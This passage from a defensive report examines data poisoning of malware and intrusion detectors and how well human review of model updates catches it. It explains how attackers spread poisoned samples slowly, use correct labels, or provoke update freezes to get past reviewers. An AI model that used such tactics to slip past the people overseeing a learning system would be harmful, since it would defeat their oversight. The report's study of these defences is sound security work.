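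Developers can shorten the list by training the new version to stay close to the old one. Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old version's outputs, which roughly halved the negative flips in many of their tests but often reduced detection somewhat. Krisiloff gave less weight to training samples that the old version had misjudged, which reduced new errors from 0.12% to 0.09% and slightly improved accuracy. Both methods make the review easier, but they also weaken the pressure in training to correct the old version's mistakes. If the old version already contains poison, they may help to preserve it, though neither study tested this.

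The same review works for anomaly detectors, with simulated attacks in place of labelled malware. For the file server in the earlier example, the reference set could include thefts of 110, 140 and 200 GB. The original detector flags all three. After nine of the intruder's weekly steps, the review would show that the updated detector accepts the first two.

This comparison can still miss a backdoor if no reference file contains the attacker's pattern. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) reports a backdoor attack that succeeded 95% of the time in one setting with 1% poisoned data. Across the experiments, the average change in F1 score on clean data was below 0.037.

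### Explaining what changed

The table of results shows which malware the new version misses, but not why. Explanation tools try to answer that by estimating how much each feature contributed to a verdict. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, apply this to updates by subtracting one version's estimates from the other's:

Δφⱼ(x) = φⱼ(x, new version) − φⱼ(x, old version)

Here φⱼ(x) is the contribution of feature j to the score of input x. They estimate it by replacing the feature with its average value in the training data and measuring how far the score falls. For one of the 31 newly missed files, the result might look like this, if the classifier flags scores above zero:

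| Feature | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual installer | +1.0 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Code that deletes backups | +1.4 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Score | +1.8 | −0.3 | −2.1 |

The file still contains code that deletes backups, and the new version still counts that code against it. But the installer now counts more strongly in the file's favor, so the reviewer knows to look for that installer in the new training data.

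In practice, the summed contributions rarely match the change in score exactly. Hemmat and Fatemi tested their method on 45 pairs of models and found an exact match for only five. The two models in each of those five pairs also ranked the same ten features highest, so there was probably little or no change to explain. For random forests, the contributions changed by 36 units on average and the mismatch averaged almost 30. Larger changes in the explanation did usually accompany larger changes in the model's output. The method is therefore better for finding features to investigate than for accounting for a verdict. The tests used three small datasets, on breast cancer, wine and handwritten digits, and the paired models differed in their settings, not their training data, so the results are not direct evidence about poisoned updates.

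Another approach describes the disagreements with rules. DeltaXplainer, presented in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), looks for simple conditions under which two models give different predictions. In the worked example, a useful rule would be "the file uses this installer and is smaller than 2 MB". Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, instead compare rules that describe older and newer samples of one malware family. This comparison explains how the malware changed, but a reviewer would still have to find out how the detector responded. The newer samples were synthetic variants, according to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026).

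The most relevant system for intrusion detection comes from Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, a conference paper from 2026. Their framework stores a profile of how important each feature is to the detector on a reference batch of traffic. It calculates a new profile for every later batch and compares the two:

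δ = average of |new importance − old importance| / larger of the two

The average covers the features that rank near the top of either profile. If a feature's importance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, that feature contributes 0.4 to the average. This step requires no labels. When recent values of δ differ enough from earlier ones, the framework reports drift, requests labels and trains on the next few batches.

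Drago and colleagues tested the framework on NSL-KDD, a widely used collection of network records, which they arranged so that the traffic changed suddenly and later changed back. The framework detected both changes after a slight delay. The profiles showed that, before the first change, one of the classifiers relied most on the number of bytes sent. After adapting, it relied most on a code for the connection's status. The framework needed labels for only 5.4% of the records. Drago and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of systems that used every label, but its error rate was about three times as high, at 3.4% against 1.1% for one classifier and 6.7% against 2.2% for the other.

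The study examined natural drift, not poisoning, and no analysts took part, so it didn't test whether the profiles help people decide whether to accept an update. It also compares profiles from different batches of traffic, so a difference can come from the traffic, the detector or both. Running both versions on one reference set would isolate the detector, which is what a reviewer needs. Each profile also averages over 1,000 records. Drago and colleagues consider this an advantage because a few noisy records hardly affect the average, but a few records from a rare kind of attack would hardly affect it either. For the worked example, a reviewer would learn more from explanations of the 31 newly missed files than from a profile of the whole reference set.

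*Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) compared SHAP explanations of poisoned and clean models for simulated groups of cooperating agents, and found a statistically significant difference with just 100 test samples. But 40% of the data was poisoned, and the model's performance had already fallen to 63%, which was enough to show that something was wrong without an explanation.

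An attacker may also be able to mislead the explanations. Hemmat and Fatemi cite earlier work showing that attackers can manipulate explanation methods that, like theirs, alter the input and observe the result. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that hostile records could bias their importance scores. They suggest filtering out the most unusual records first, but this would be little help against gradual poisoning.

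### Tracing the change to its source

Once the reviewer knows that the installer matters, they can search the new training data for files that use it and group those files by sender. This search finds the 120 programs and the three accounts. The reviewer can only group the files this way if the company recorded who sent each one.

When no single feature stands out, software can look for the training samples that most influenced a verdict. *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) tested this idea on a small scale, with 500 training examples per class and five targets, and proposed it as a way to find the poisoned samples behind a wrong decision. NIST's AI 100-2e2025 report (2025) describes a related technique called poison forensics, which starts from an attack noticed in use and traces it back to the malicious training samples. A reviewer can run the same kind of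 search before accepting the update, starting from errors on the reference set.

Influence estimates can be wrong, so the reviewer should confirm the result by retraining without the suspect files. If detection of the family returns to about 90%, those files probably caused the drop. The company should also retrain without 96 randomly chosen harmless files. If that restores detection too, the drop came from chance variation in training, and the three accounts had little effect on it.

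Even a clear result doesn't prove an attack. The three accounts might belong to developers at a new software company that happens to use the installer. The reviewer could check whether the programs have real users, when the accounts were created, and whether they have uploaded anything else. However, the reviewer doesn't need to know whether it was an attack before rejecting the update, because a classifier that misses 39% of a known family is a bad replacement for one that misses 8%, whoever caused the change. The senders' intentions matter for later decisions, such as whether to block the accounts and search their older uploads.

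All of this depends on records that the company must create before it needs them:

| For each training sample | For each version of the model |
|---|---|
| When it arrived and who sent it | The version it started from |
| Its label, who or what assigned it, and any later changes | The exact data, code and settings used |
| Which versions trained on it | Test results, and who approved it and why |

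The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends keeping such records in a cryptographically signed database that lets people add entries but not secretly alter existing ones. Whoever revises a piece of data should sign the revision, and training should stop if the database fails its certificate check. These measures protect data only after it arrives. A signature on one of the 96 programs would prove only that nobody had altered it since the upload, so the useful part of the record is the sender's identity.

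### Accept, reject, retrain or roll back

The reviewer now has several options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No attack type got clearly worse, and the main changes have a known cause | The reference set may have missed something |
| Reject | The new version is worse in an important way, and the cause is unknown | The old version keeps its existing errors |
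| Retrain without the suspect data | The reviewer has found the likely cause | Honest samples may go too, and the result needs another review |
| Roll back | The harmful version is already in use | The detector loses what it has learned since |

In the worked example, the company should keep the current version and retrain without the 96 programs. If it urgently needs the improvements, it could run both versions in the meantime and flag any file that either one flags. On the reference set, running both would detect 97.3% of malware instead of 96.4%, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%.

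Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, requires more than a stored copy of the model. Krisiloff points out that other parts of a security system depend on a model's exact outputs. A rule might raise an alert when a web address scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if it is also on a blacklist, and lists of known exceptions cover the errors of one version. An operator therefore has to store each version's thresholds, rules and exception lists, and restore them along with the model. They also have to remove the suspect data from the training window and any replay buffer, or the detector will learn the same thing again at the next update.

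The operator must also decide how far to roll the detector back. If the first suspect sample arrived eight weeks ago and the detector updates weekly, the last eight versions may all contain poison. An operator who keeps only the last five may have no clean version to restore. If each version builds on the one before, the operator has to restart from the last version before the first suspect sample and retrain on the later data without the suspect samples. The operator should then use the restored detector to recheck whatever the poisoned versions let through.

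### Protecting and refreshing the reference set

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately before launch. The company needs a separate limit for each attack type, such as a maximum fall in accuracy of five percentage points from the baseline model. A single pass mark would not have stopped the update in the worked example, because its overall accuracy improved.

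The reference set should be protected at least as well as the model. People who can start a training run shouldn't be able to edit it, and its labels should come from the company's own analysts. Testers who rely on shared verdicts can let in crafted files, as happened in 2013 when two ended up in AV-Test's test set. The NSA guidance says that training and evaluation data must not overlap. For malware, that rule should also cover near-copies, because a classifier that has trained on almost the same file may recognise it while missing other members of the family.

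A reference set that never changes becomes less useful because it can't show that the detector has stopped catching an attack that first appeared last month. But adding new cases gives the attacker another chance to insert poisoned data. New cases should therefore come from outside the ordinary training stream, such as from investigated incidents and attacks the company simulates, and analysts should verify each one. Keeping the old cases as a fixed core and reporting results on new cases separately also helps, because otherwise a change in the score might come from a change in the test rather than in the detector.

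When analysts add a new attack to the test set, they can also run stored older versions of the detector on it. If a version from six months ago catches the attack and the current one doesn't, the detector has lost an ability that nobody was testing for, and the operator has a reason to search the training data from those six months for poisoning.

### What guidance and one manual ask for

The NSA guidance says that operators need to verify and validate a system each time they introduce new data or user feedback, and should handle that data as securely as the original training data. This supports reviewing every update, including small ones. The guidance also warns that subtle changes to data can look valid to human reviewers but still affect what a machine learns.

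Its advice on telling drift from poisoning is less helpful here, because an operator who used it as a rule would classify gradual poisoning as drift, as the attacker wants. It says that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, and that abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack. That fits the known attacks on Gmail and Microsoft, which came in bursts, but the 96 programs arrived at a steady rate of 12 a week among about 5,000 others.

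NIST is more cautious about targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It suggests access controls, checks on the data, and proof of the data's origin and integrity. For backdoors, it also covers methods that inspect a trained model before deployment, including one that uses explanations to look for differences between clean and poisoned models. Most of these methods come from image recognition, and NIST cites a result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. The installer in the worked example, for instance, could be a planted signal or just a popular tool. The NIST report's section on poisoning concentrates on technical defences and doesn't include a step at which a person approves an update.

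Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, in the manual for IDPS-ESCAPE, calls for analysts to review model updates and for manual approval of significant changes to the baseline, the detector's picture of normal behaviour. IDPS-ESCAPE is a project that combines signature-based and anomaly-based intrusion detection. The manual advises operators to freeze updates when they detect unusual drift, record where training data came from, log every training run and keep earlier versions for rollback. It also recommends separate permissions for monitoring, configuring and training the detector, so that one stolen account can't do all three.

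The manual suggests automatic alerts when a key feature shifts by more than, for example, 20%, when drift is faster than in the past, or when several related features shift together. It doesn't specify whether to measure the 20% from the last version or from a fixed baseline, and only the fixed baseline would catch a slow attack like the one on the file server. The alert for faster drift would miss an attacker who stays within the usual pace of change.

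The manual also advises operators to inject simulated attacks during training and evaluation, check that the detector catches them, and add those it catches to the training data as labelled anomalies. This can strengthen the detector, but an attack used for training no longer belongs in the reference set, so the operator must keep separate simulated attacks for testing only. These recommendations are based on research and the developers' experience, and the manual reports no test of how often analysts who follow them would stop a poisoned update.

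## How reliable is human review?

Nobody knows how often people would catch gradual poisoning. None of the studies discussed here gave analysts a series of slightly different models, some of them poisoned, and counted how many of the poisoned ones they stopped. Researchers have studied parts of the task, such as how many files an analyst can examine and which files reach the analyst, often with a simulated analyst instead of a real one. Simple arithmetic on their figures suggests that people who check individual samples would rarely notice a patient attacker.

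### Where does the figure of 80 samples a day come from?

An operator's labelling budget is the number of samples that its analysts can examine in a given period. *SEED* states that a typical analyst can review about 80 samples a day, citing *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015). That paper simulated a malware detector that retrained every week, and 80 reviews a day was one of the budgets it tested for the whole system. It highlighted this budget because further reviews added little accuracy, and it did not measure how fast any analyst worked. Before *SEED*, *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of bias in malware experiments, had cited the figure as an estimate of what an average company, rather than one analyst, could label in a day.

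The simulation was also small compared with the work of a real antivirus company. It used 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years, or about 1,200 a day, so 80 reviews a day covered roughly one file in 15. Those files came from a sample of about 1% of VirusTotal's submissions. To review the same share of all submissions, analysts would have had to examine about 8,000 files a day.

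Someone who reviews 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, far less than a thorough analysis takes. *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019) used files labelled by analysts at the internet company Verisign, who needed more than ten hours on average for a sample they had not seen before. *MOTIF* (2021), which presents a malware collection with carefully checked labels, also cites an average of ten hours, and mentions experts who spent days or weeks on a single file. At ten hours each, 80 full analyses a day would require 100 analysts. Most verdicts don't need a full analysis, but six minutes is probably only enough to decide whether a file looks harmful, and not to find out why somebody sent it.

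A review budget large enough to keep a detector accurate may still be far too small to catch poison. *SEED* tested budgets of 50 to 250 labels a month, or at most about eight a day. On one set of Android apps, going from 50 to 250 labels raised the score for detecting later malware from 0.915 to 0.944, where 1 is perfect. On a set of Windows files, the score rose from 0.793 to 0.810, with lower scores at two budgets in between. An operator who looked only at these scores would see little reason to pay for more reviews.

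### What are the chances of catching a hostile sample?

Suppose that a company receives 50,000 new samples a day, that 50 of them are hostile, and that its analysts check 80 chosen at random. Over 30 days they check 2,400 samples. The chance that they look at a hostile one at least once is

1 − (1 − 50/50,000)^2,400 ≈ 91%.

But an analyst can look at a hostile sample without recognising it. If reviewers recognise one in twenty, the chance that they catch any in 30 days is only

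1 − (1 − 0.05 × 50/50,000)^2,400 ≈ 11%.

At this rate, the company would need about 173 days to have an even chance of catching one.

An attacker who needs a fixed number of samples doesn't improve their overall odds by sending them more slowly. If they spread the same 1,500 samples over 300 days, the analysts have ten times as long to find one, and the chance over the whole campaign is still 11%. The attacker gains time before discovery, but to lower the chance of discovery they have to use fewer samples:

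| Hostile samples in the whole campaign | Chance that analysts look at one | Chance that they recognise one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 1,500 | 91% | 11% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 55% |

This makes random checks less reliable against backdoors and attacks on a single program, which may need a few hundred samples or fewer.

Even these numbers may be too optimistic, because they assume that recognising one sample is independent of recognising another. Samples from one campaign probably resemble each other, so a reviewer who misses one is likely to miss the next. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the reviewers can recognise this kind of attack at all. The chance of catching it within 30 days is then 5% of 91%, or about 4.5%, and it never rises above 5%, however many samples they check.

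### Which files reach the analyst?

Few systems choose files for review at random. Miller and colleagues' system labels a file malicious if enough antivirus engines flag it or if its own model gives it a very high score. It sends analysts the highest-scoring remaining files and labels everything else harmless. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 17 percentage points more malware than a system that sent analysts the files its model was least sure about.

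Analysts never see the files that such a model scores as clearly harmless. If the attacker's files are among them, the 91% chance in the example falls to zero. An operator could reserve some checks for randomly chosen files. If 20 of the 80 daily checks were reserved this way, they would give analysts a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,500 hostile samples, regardless of how the model had scored them.

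Another option is to send analysts the files that a drift detector ranks as most unusual. Yang and colleagues tested attacks on malware classifiers paired with two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. They assumed an analyst examines a fixed number of the most unusual files from one month and blocks any malware among them. An attack succeeded only if the classifier accepted the malware and the drift detector did not rank it among the files sent to the analyst.

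| | BODMAS (Windows files) | AndroZoo (Android apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the initial training set | 22,306 | 45,489 |
| Files in the month under review | 6,212 | 4,103 |
| Files the analyst could examine | 500 (8%) | 500 (12%), or 200 (5%) in one experiment |

Without the drift detector, the classifier accepted between 87% and 100% of the malware that carried the attacker's pattern when Yang and colleagues made the largest changes to files that they tested. With the drift detector added, larger changes or more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less successful, because the detector then flagged the malware as unusual and sent it to the analyst. This effect depended on the tool's internal design, and some designs were much easier to get past than others.

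The result is encouraging for defense against a greedy attacker, but less so for gradual poisoning, since a patient attacker keeps the changes small anyway. Yang and colleagues retrained the models only once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over a long campaign. Their analyst also saw 500 of the 6,212 Windows files and never made a mistake. At the sampling rate in the earlier example, 80 in 50,000, the analyst would have seen about ten.

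Yang and colleagues also assumed that an analyst roughly checks every file before it enters the training set and always labels it correctly. The poison still got in because the attack was clean-label, meaning that the poisoned files had correct labels.

Attackers may also be able to divide the analysts' attention. *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026) simulated several attackers who disguised their traffic in different ways and struck one after another. The attacks reduced the detector's accuracy to an average of 35%, compared with about 68% in earlier work. In one test with four attackers, retraining brought accuracy back to 88% or more each time, but it fell again when the next attacker used a new disguise. These were evasion attacks, and no analysts took part. But analysts reviewing poisoned data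 would face the same problem, because 80 daily checks spread over four unexplained changes leave only 20 for each.

### How often are reviewers right?

The best-known error rates for malware reviewers are assumptions. Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers of different quality and measured how much malware the resulting detector caught at a false alarm rate of 0.5%:

| Reviewers | Malware detected |
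|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Recognise 90% of malware, wrongly flag 5% of harmless files | 82% |
| Never wrong | 89% |

The imperfect reviewers still provided more than half the benefit of perfect ones. This result is useful for ordinary detection, but Miller and colleagues chose the 90% and 5% figures themselves and left a comparison with real reviewers to future work.

The study's perfect reviewer also had the benefit of hindsight. Its answers came from antivirus scans made at least eight months after a file first appeared, and a file counted as malicious if at least four of 32 engines flagged it. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% had at least five more detections in the last scan than in the first. An analyst who has to decide today doesn't have those later results, though an expert may notice things the engines miss.

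*MOTIF* describes the error rate of manual analysis as negligible. This applies to labels from careful investigations, where analysts often publish the evidence for their conclusions. It is little evidence of how accurate a reviewer would be with six minutes per file.

In *Humans vs. machines in malware classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to find out which features of a suspicious program people prioritise when they classify it, such as its static properties or its behaviour when it runs, and to compare people with machine-learning models. A reviewer who relies on different features from the classifier may catch a file that fools it. But judging whether a program is malicious is a different task from judging whether a harmless program is part of a poisoning campaign, and people who do the first well may not be able to do the second.

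The "one in twenty" figure in the sampling example is therefore not based on any measurement. The true figure could be much higher if the attacker is careless, or close to zero if the poisoned files are ordinary programs and the reviewer sees them one at a time.

### Too many alarms and too much trust

Analysts who review training data usually have to handle alerts as well. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% that judges 50,000 samples a day produces about 500 false alarms. Checking them at six minutes each would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. A smaller team has to work faster, ignore some alarms or raise the detector's threshold, which lets more attacks through. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can deliberately add to the workload by sending junk that sets off alarms.

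Searching for poisoned samples adds to the overload. Suppose the reviewers in the sampling example wrongly suspect 1% of honest samples. In 30 days they would follow up about 24 false leads and, on average, 0.12 real ones. With about 200 false leads for every real one, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next lead to be real.

Approving updates can become a habit in the same way. If one update in 200 is poisoned, a reviewer who approves every update without reading it is right 99.5% of the time, so a good record doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful. An operator could test its reviewers by occasionally putting a deliberately damaged version of the detector in the queue, where it can do no harm, and checking whether they reject it.

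People may also accept a machine's advice without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. This is a particular danger here because the advice often comes from the system under review. A poisoned classifier may give the attacker's file a reassuring score, and a drift detector trained on the same poison may put the file at the bottom of the list. A reviewer can reduce the risk by using the baseline model's scores and writing down a verdict before looking at the detector's. It is hard to say how much this would help. The simulations by Miller and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues fixed the analyst's error rate in advance, so a misleading score could not affect it.

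Language models could help reviewers, for example by summarising what a file does or comparing it with thousands of earlier ones. The effect on reliability depends on how many samples people check and what share of the hostile ones they recognise. Suppose an assistant lets the team in the example check 240 samples a day instead of 80. If the reviewers still recognise one hostile sample in twenty, their chance of catching at least one in 30 days rises from 11% to 30%. But if they start to trust the summaries and recognise only one in sixty, the chance falls back to 11%, even though the team believes it is checking three times as much.

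A good assistant might improve recognition too. The closest evidence in the studies discussed here is mixed and comes from a language model working without an analyst. In Noor and Jiang's experiments, the model recognised an attack but often drew too broad a rule from it, a serious weakness in a reviewer that decides what a detector should learn. An assistant that reads files and messages from outsiders may also encounter text written to mislead it. None of these studies measured how analysts perform with such an assistant when some of the updates are poisoned.

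### What people can add

Unlike a drift detector, a human reviewer can find out things that aren't in the data. In the file server example, an analyst can ask the IT department about the backups.

Analysts can also trace a suspicious sample to its source. If the 1,500 hostile samples came from five accounts, with 300 from each, an analyst who suspects one file can search for the sender's other uploads and find the remaining 299 within minutes. Catching one sample can therefore expose a fifth of the campaign, or all of it if the accounts have something in common. An 11% chance of catching a single sample is thus more useful than it sounds, provided that the company recorded who sent each one.

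An analyst who finds wrong labels months late can still repair much of the damage to later versions of a detector, but can't undo its failure to catch malware in the meantime. In a test in *SEED*, the researchers deliberately corrupted labels and later retrained the detector with correct ones. With 40% of the labels wrong, the score for detecting later Android malware fell to 0.56 in one setting. Correct labels restored it to about 0.87, and it made almost no difference whether they arrived after one, three or eleven months. However, no attacker chose the errors in this test, and after a clean-label attack the analyst would have to find and remove the poisoned files instead.

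Finally, a person with the authority to stop learning can use it while somebody investigates, even without proof of an attack.

### When review gives false assurance

Review can do harm if an approval makes people trust data or models that nobody has properly checked. In some systems, approval also increases the influence of the approved data. Miller and colleagues gave files that an analyst had labelled harmless ten times the normal weight in training, because the few expert labels would otherwise be outweighed by the many labels from antivirus engines. This helps the detector correct its false alarms. But if one of those files belonged to a clean-label attack, the analyst's correct verdict would give the poison ten times the normal weight. Miller and colleagues did not test this case.

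Comparing the new version's verdicts with those of older versions avoids much of this difficulty, and the workload is manageable. In the example of the malware classifier that learned to trust an unusual installer, one person reviewing 80 disagreements a day could examine all 130 in less than two days.

Yet a gradual attack can get past this kind of review too. In that example, detection of one malware family fell from 92 files to 61 in a single update. An attacker could spread the loss over 31 updates, with each new version missing one more file. One file in 92 is 1.1%, slightly less than the 1.2% of malware that Ghiani and colleagues' more stable neural network newly missed in an average update. A careful reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it would see nothing unusual and could reasonably approve all 31 updates, after which the detector would miss 39% of the family.

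A comparison with a fixed baseline would show the total loss. The reviewer would still have to decide when to act, perhaps at the fifth lost file or the tenth, while each update also brought real improvements that colleagues were waiting for. No experiment described here has tested how people make that decision.

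## What does it cost to slow learning down while people check?

While people review an update, the old detector stays in use and misses attacks that the new one might catch. The harm from waiting depends on how fast the detector goes out of date. Android malware classifiers can lose much of their accuracy within months, while Windows classifiers often lose only a few percentage points in a year. A two-day review does little harm in either case, but a freeze of several months can leave many more attacks undetected.

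### How quickly do detectors go out of date?

Researchers can accidentally hide the problem if they mix old and new files before splitting them into training and test data. The classifier may then learn from files newer than the test files, including close relatives of the test malware. *TESSERACT* set stricter rules for Android. All training apps must be older than the test apps, harmless and malicious test apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic, at about 10%.

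Under these rules, the study trained three well-known classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. It then averaged each classifier's monthly F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, giving the first and last months half weight. *DRMD* (2025) uses the same measure. Over the 24 months, the classifiers averaged 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64. The first two had scored 0.91 and 0.83 on the same collection when the training and test apps had mixed dates.

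Later Android studies found similar losses. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of apps and saw its score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, used more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained only on the first two years. For Windows, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, in *BODMAS*, tested older classifiers on files that appeared between October 2019 and September 2020, and the decline was much smaller:

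| Files | Training data | F1 at first | F1 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 2014 | 0.91 (dates mixed) | 0.58 on average in 2015–16 |
| Android | One year of apps | 0.99 | 0.76 after six months |
| Android | 2013–14 | 0.97 | 0.59 in 2016–17, 0.47 in 2018–25 |
| Windows | 2017–18 | 0.99 | 0.95 in October 2019, 0.92 in September 2020 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on how much of the test data is malware. But Alam and colleagues also found a large difference between the platforms when they ran the same kinds of model on both. A neural network with no updates missed 69.8% of malware over 18 months of Android apps, while the same type of network missed 2.9% over six months of Windows files.

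Training data matters too. In the BODMAS tests, a classifier trained on a much larger collection of Windows files still scored 0.96 in September 2020. One trained mostly on packed malware, whose code is compressed or encrypted, fell to 0.47 in August.

An ageing detector may seem to be improving if its operator counts only false alarms. In tests by Haque and colleagues, one classifier's false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% between the first and last periods, while its miss rate rose from 1.7% to 64%.

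### What do regular updates recover?

Chen and colleagues also measured how much updates help. They started with apps from 2012, added a fixed number of newly labelled apps every month, and tested each version on the following month, up to the end of 2018. Without updates, the classifier missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best older method missed 14% and their own missed 9%. Their method tends to pick apps whose closest neighbours in the training data have conflicting labels, which helps it find new malware families early. A second collection, tested from July 2020 to December 2021, was harder:

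| Labels per month | Malware missed, 2013–18 | Malware missed, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 21.5% |

The false alarm rate stayed at about 0.5% or below throughout.

Labelling a small share of the files brings most of the benefit. In *TESSERACT*, labelling 1% of new apps, or 709 over two years, raised the linear classifier's average score from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* reports that analysts can skip up to 90% of the labels, on both Android and Windows, if the detector labels its most confident cases itself. For Windows, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues kept the F1 score above 0.97 by labelling 1% of each month's files, roughly 60 to 120. Choosing those files at random worked almost as well as more elaborate methods.

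These numbers would not carry over directly to a large company. The 200 monthly labels in the tests by Chen and colleagues covered about 4–9% of the apps. A company that receives 50,000 files a day would have to label at least 60,000 a month to match that share, though nobody knows whether it would need to. *SEED* found that the score of Chen and colleagues' method on BODMAS fell from 0.795 to 0.613 when only part of the training data had labels.

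The tests also assumed that labels would always arrive on time. Like Miller and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used later antivirus verdicts in place of analysts. Alam and colleagues point out that real labels often come late, because automatic analysis systems have queues and analysts are scarce. Their neural network missed 33.1% of the Android malware even with correct labels for every app each month.

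Updates can undo other protections as well. *REPLICANT* (2026) studied classifiers hardened against evasion by training on disguised malware. Over a three-year test, updating an ordinary classifier with newly labelled files raised its average F1 score from 0.27 to 0.49. But when a hardened classifier was updated in the same way, an attacker who knew the model evaded it 19.4% of the time. Repeating the hardening at each update reduced this to 0.6% without lowering the F1 score. A reviewer should therefore test updates against disguised malware too.

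### How much does a delay cost?

The Android classifier that fell from 0.99 to 0.76 lost about 0.04 per month. The Windows classifier in the table lost about 0.03 over the year of testing, or less than 0.003 per month. If the losses were steady, delaying every update by four weeks would lower the Android classifier's performance by about 0.04 and the Windows classifier's by almost nothing. A two-day review would lower even the Android classifier's performance by less than 0.003.

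Delaying updates causes uneven losses because new malware families arrive suddenly. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues trained a classifier on files from about one month. In the following month, it missed 3% of malware from families it had seen and 43% from families it had not. The gap was smaller in most later months but never disappeared. A delay therefore does the most harm when a new family is spreading, and operators need a way to respond to that family before the next full update.

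A delay of hours can matter on a network. Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Under Fire* that attacks often succeed while analysts are still investigating. They built a program that chooses how to update an intrusion detector, and report a 30% gain in accuracy after two or three updates of only 25–30 samples each. The attackers in their study disguised traffic but did not poison the training data. Poisoning could make such small updates risky, because three crafted samples would make up 12% of a 25-sample update.

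### Comparing four update policies

An operator can choose among four broad policies:

| Policy | Exposure to new attacks | Exposure to poisoning | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | High and growing | Only through the original training data | Low, apart from dealing with missed attacks |
| Scheduled retraining with approval | Moderate: new attacks wait for the next update and its review | Moderate to low, if reviewers compare with a fixed baseline | High: labelling and regular reviews |
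| Continuous learning that people can stop | Low until someone stops it | Moderate to high: poison counts until someone notices | Moderate, with people on call |
| Continuous learning without review | Low if the labels are right | High | Low |

These ratings are judgements, because none of the studies discussed here tested all four policies against the same attacker. *More Is Never Less* (2026) describes a test that combines ageing with attack. An attacker disguises every malware sample from January 2022 onwards, and the disguised samples enter the monthly updates. The test shows how evasion affects later training, but its attacker doesn't slowly steer the detector towards a chosen mistake.

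Scheduled retraining with approval is the best default for a detector that ages as slowly as the Windows classifiers. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes, and the wait adds little risk in an ordinary month. A detector that ages quickly needs shorter intervals, or continuous learning with someone ready to stop it. That person would still need to compare the detector with a fixed baseline to notice gradual poisoning. Continuous learning without review makes sense only where outsiders supply little of the training data or a missed attack does little damage.

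Never updating isn't completely safe from poisoning either. If the original training data contained a backdoor, it stays in the detector for good.

### Tricking operators into a freeze

Some attackers would benefit if the detector stopped learning. Suppose criminals are about to release a new malware family that the current detector often misses. They first upload a few dozen crude, obviously related files from new accounts, or send harmless inputs that set off many false alarms. The operator suspects poisoning and freezes all updates. The freeze keeps the crafted files out of the training data, but it also stops the detector from learning about the new family.

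If 1,000 files of the new family arrive each week, and the detector misses 43% of them before it learns the family and 3% afterwards, a four-week freeze lets through 1,600 more files. (The number of files is invented.) A rollback would make things worse. The attack takes less effort than gradual poisoning because the attacker wants the operator to notice it.

None of the studies discussed here reports such an attack, but a false alarm limit can be triggered without one. In the BODMAS tests, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 0.24% in December 2019 to 2.14% in January and 4.82% in February, then fell to 0.13% in March. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues suggest that harmless files had changed. Under the 0.5% limit from the stop-and-restore rule for centre-based detectors, an operator would have stopped learning in January and February, when the detector may have needed to learn about those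 files. After a few such freezes, the operator might raise the limit, which would let a patient attacker poison the detector further before learning stopped.

An operator can make a freeze less useful to attackers by stopping only part of the learning. If the suspicious files came from five accounts, the operator can hold back everything from those accounts and keep training on samples from investigated incidents. Each freeze should also have an end date by which a named person must decide what to do, so that updates don't stop indefinitely by default.

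### Fast signatures beside a slow model

Operators can also let the model learn slowly and cover urgent threats with signatures. An analyst who identifies a new family of threats can write a pattern that matches it, and the operator can add the pattern without retraining the model. If the system blocks whatever either the model or a signature flags, a new signature can't make it accept something it used to block. This rule protects against the most harmful result of gradual poisoning while changes to the model are under review.

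*Trident* describes signatures as easy to evade, ineffective against new malware, and often laborious to write. They can also cause false alarms, as in the Microsoft printer incident, so a person should test even an urgent signature on a collection of harmless files.

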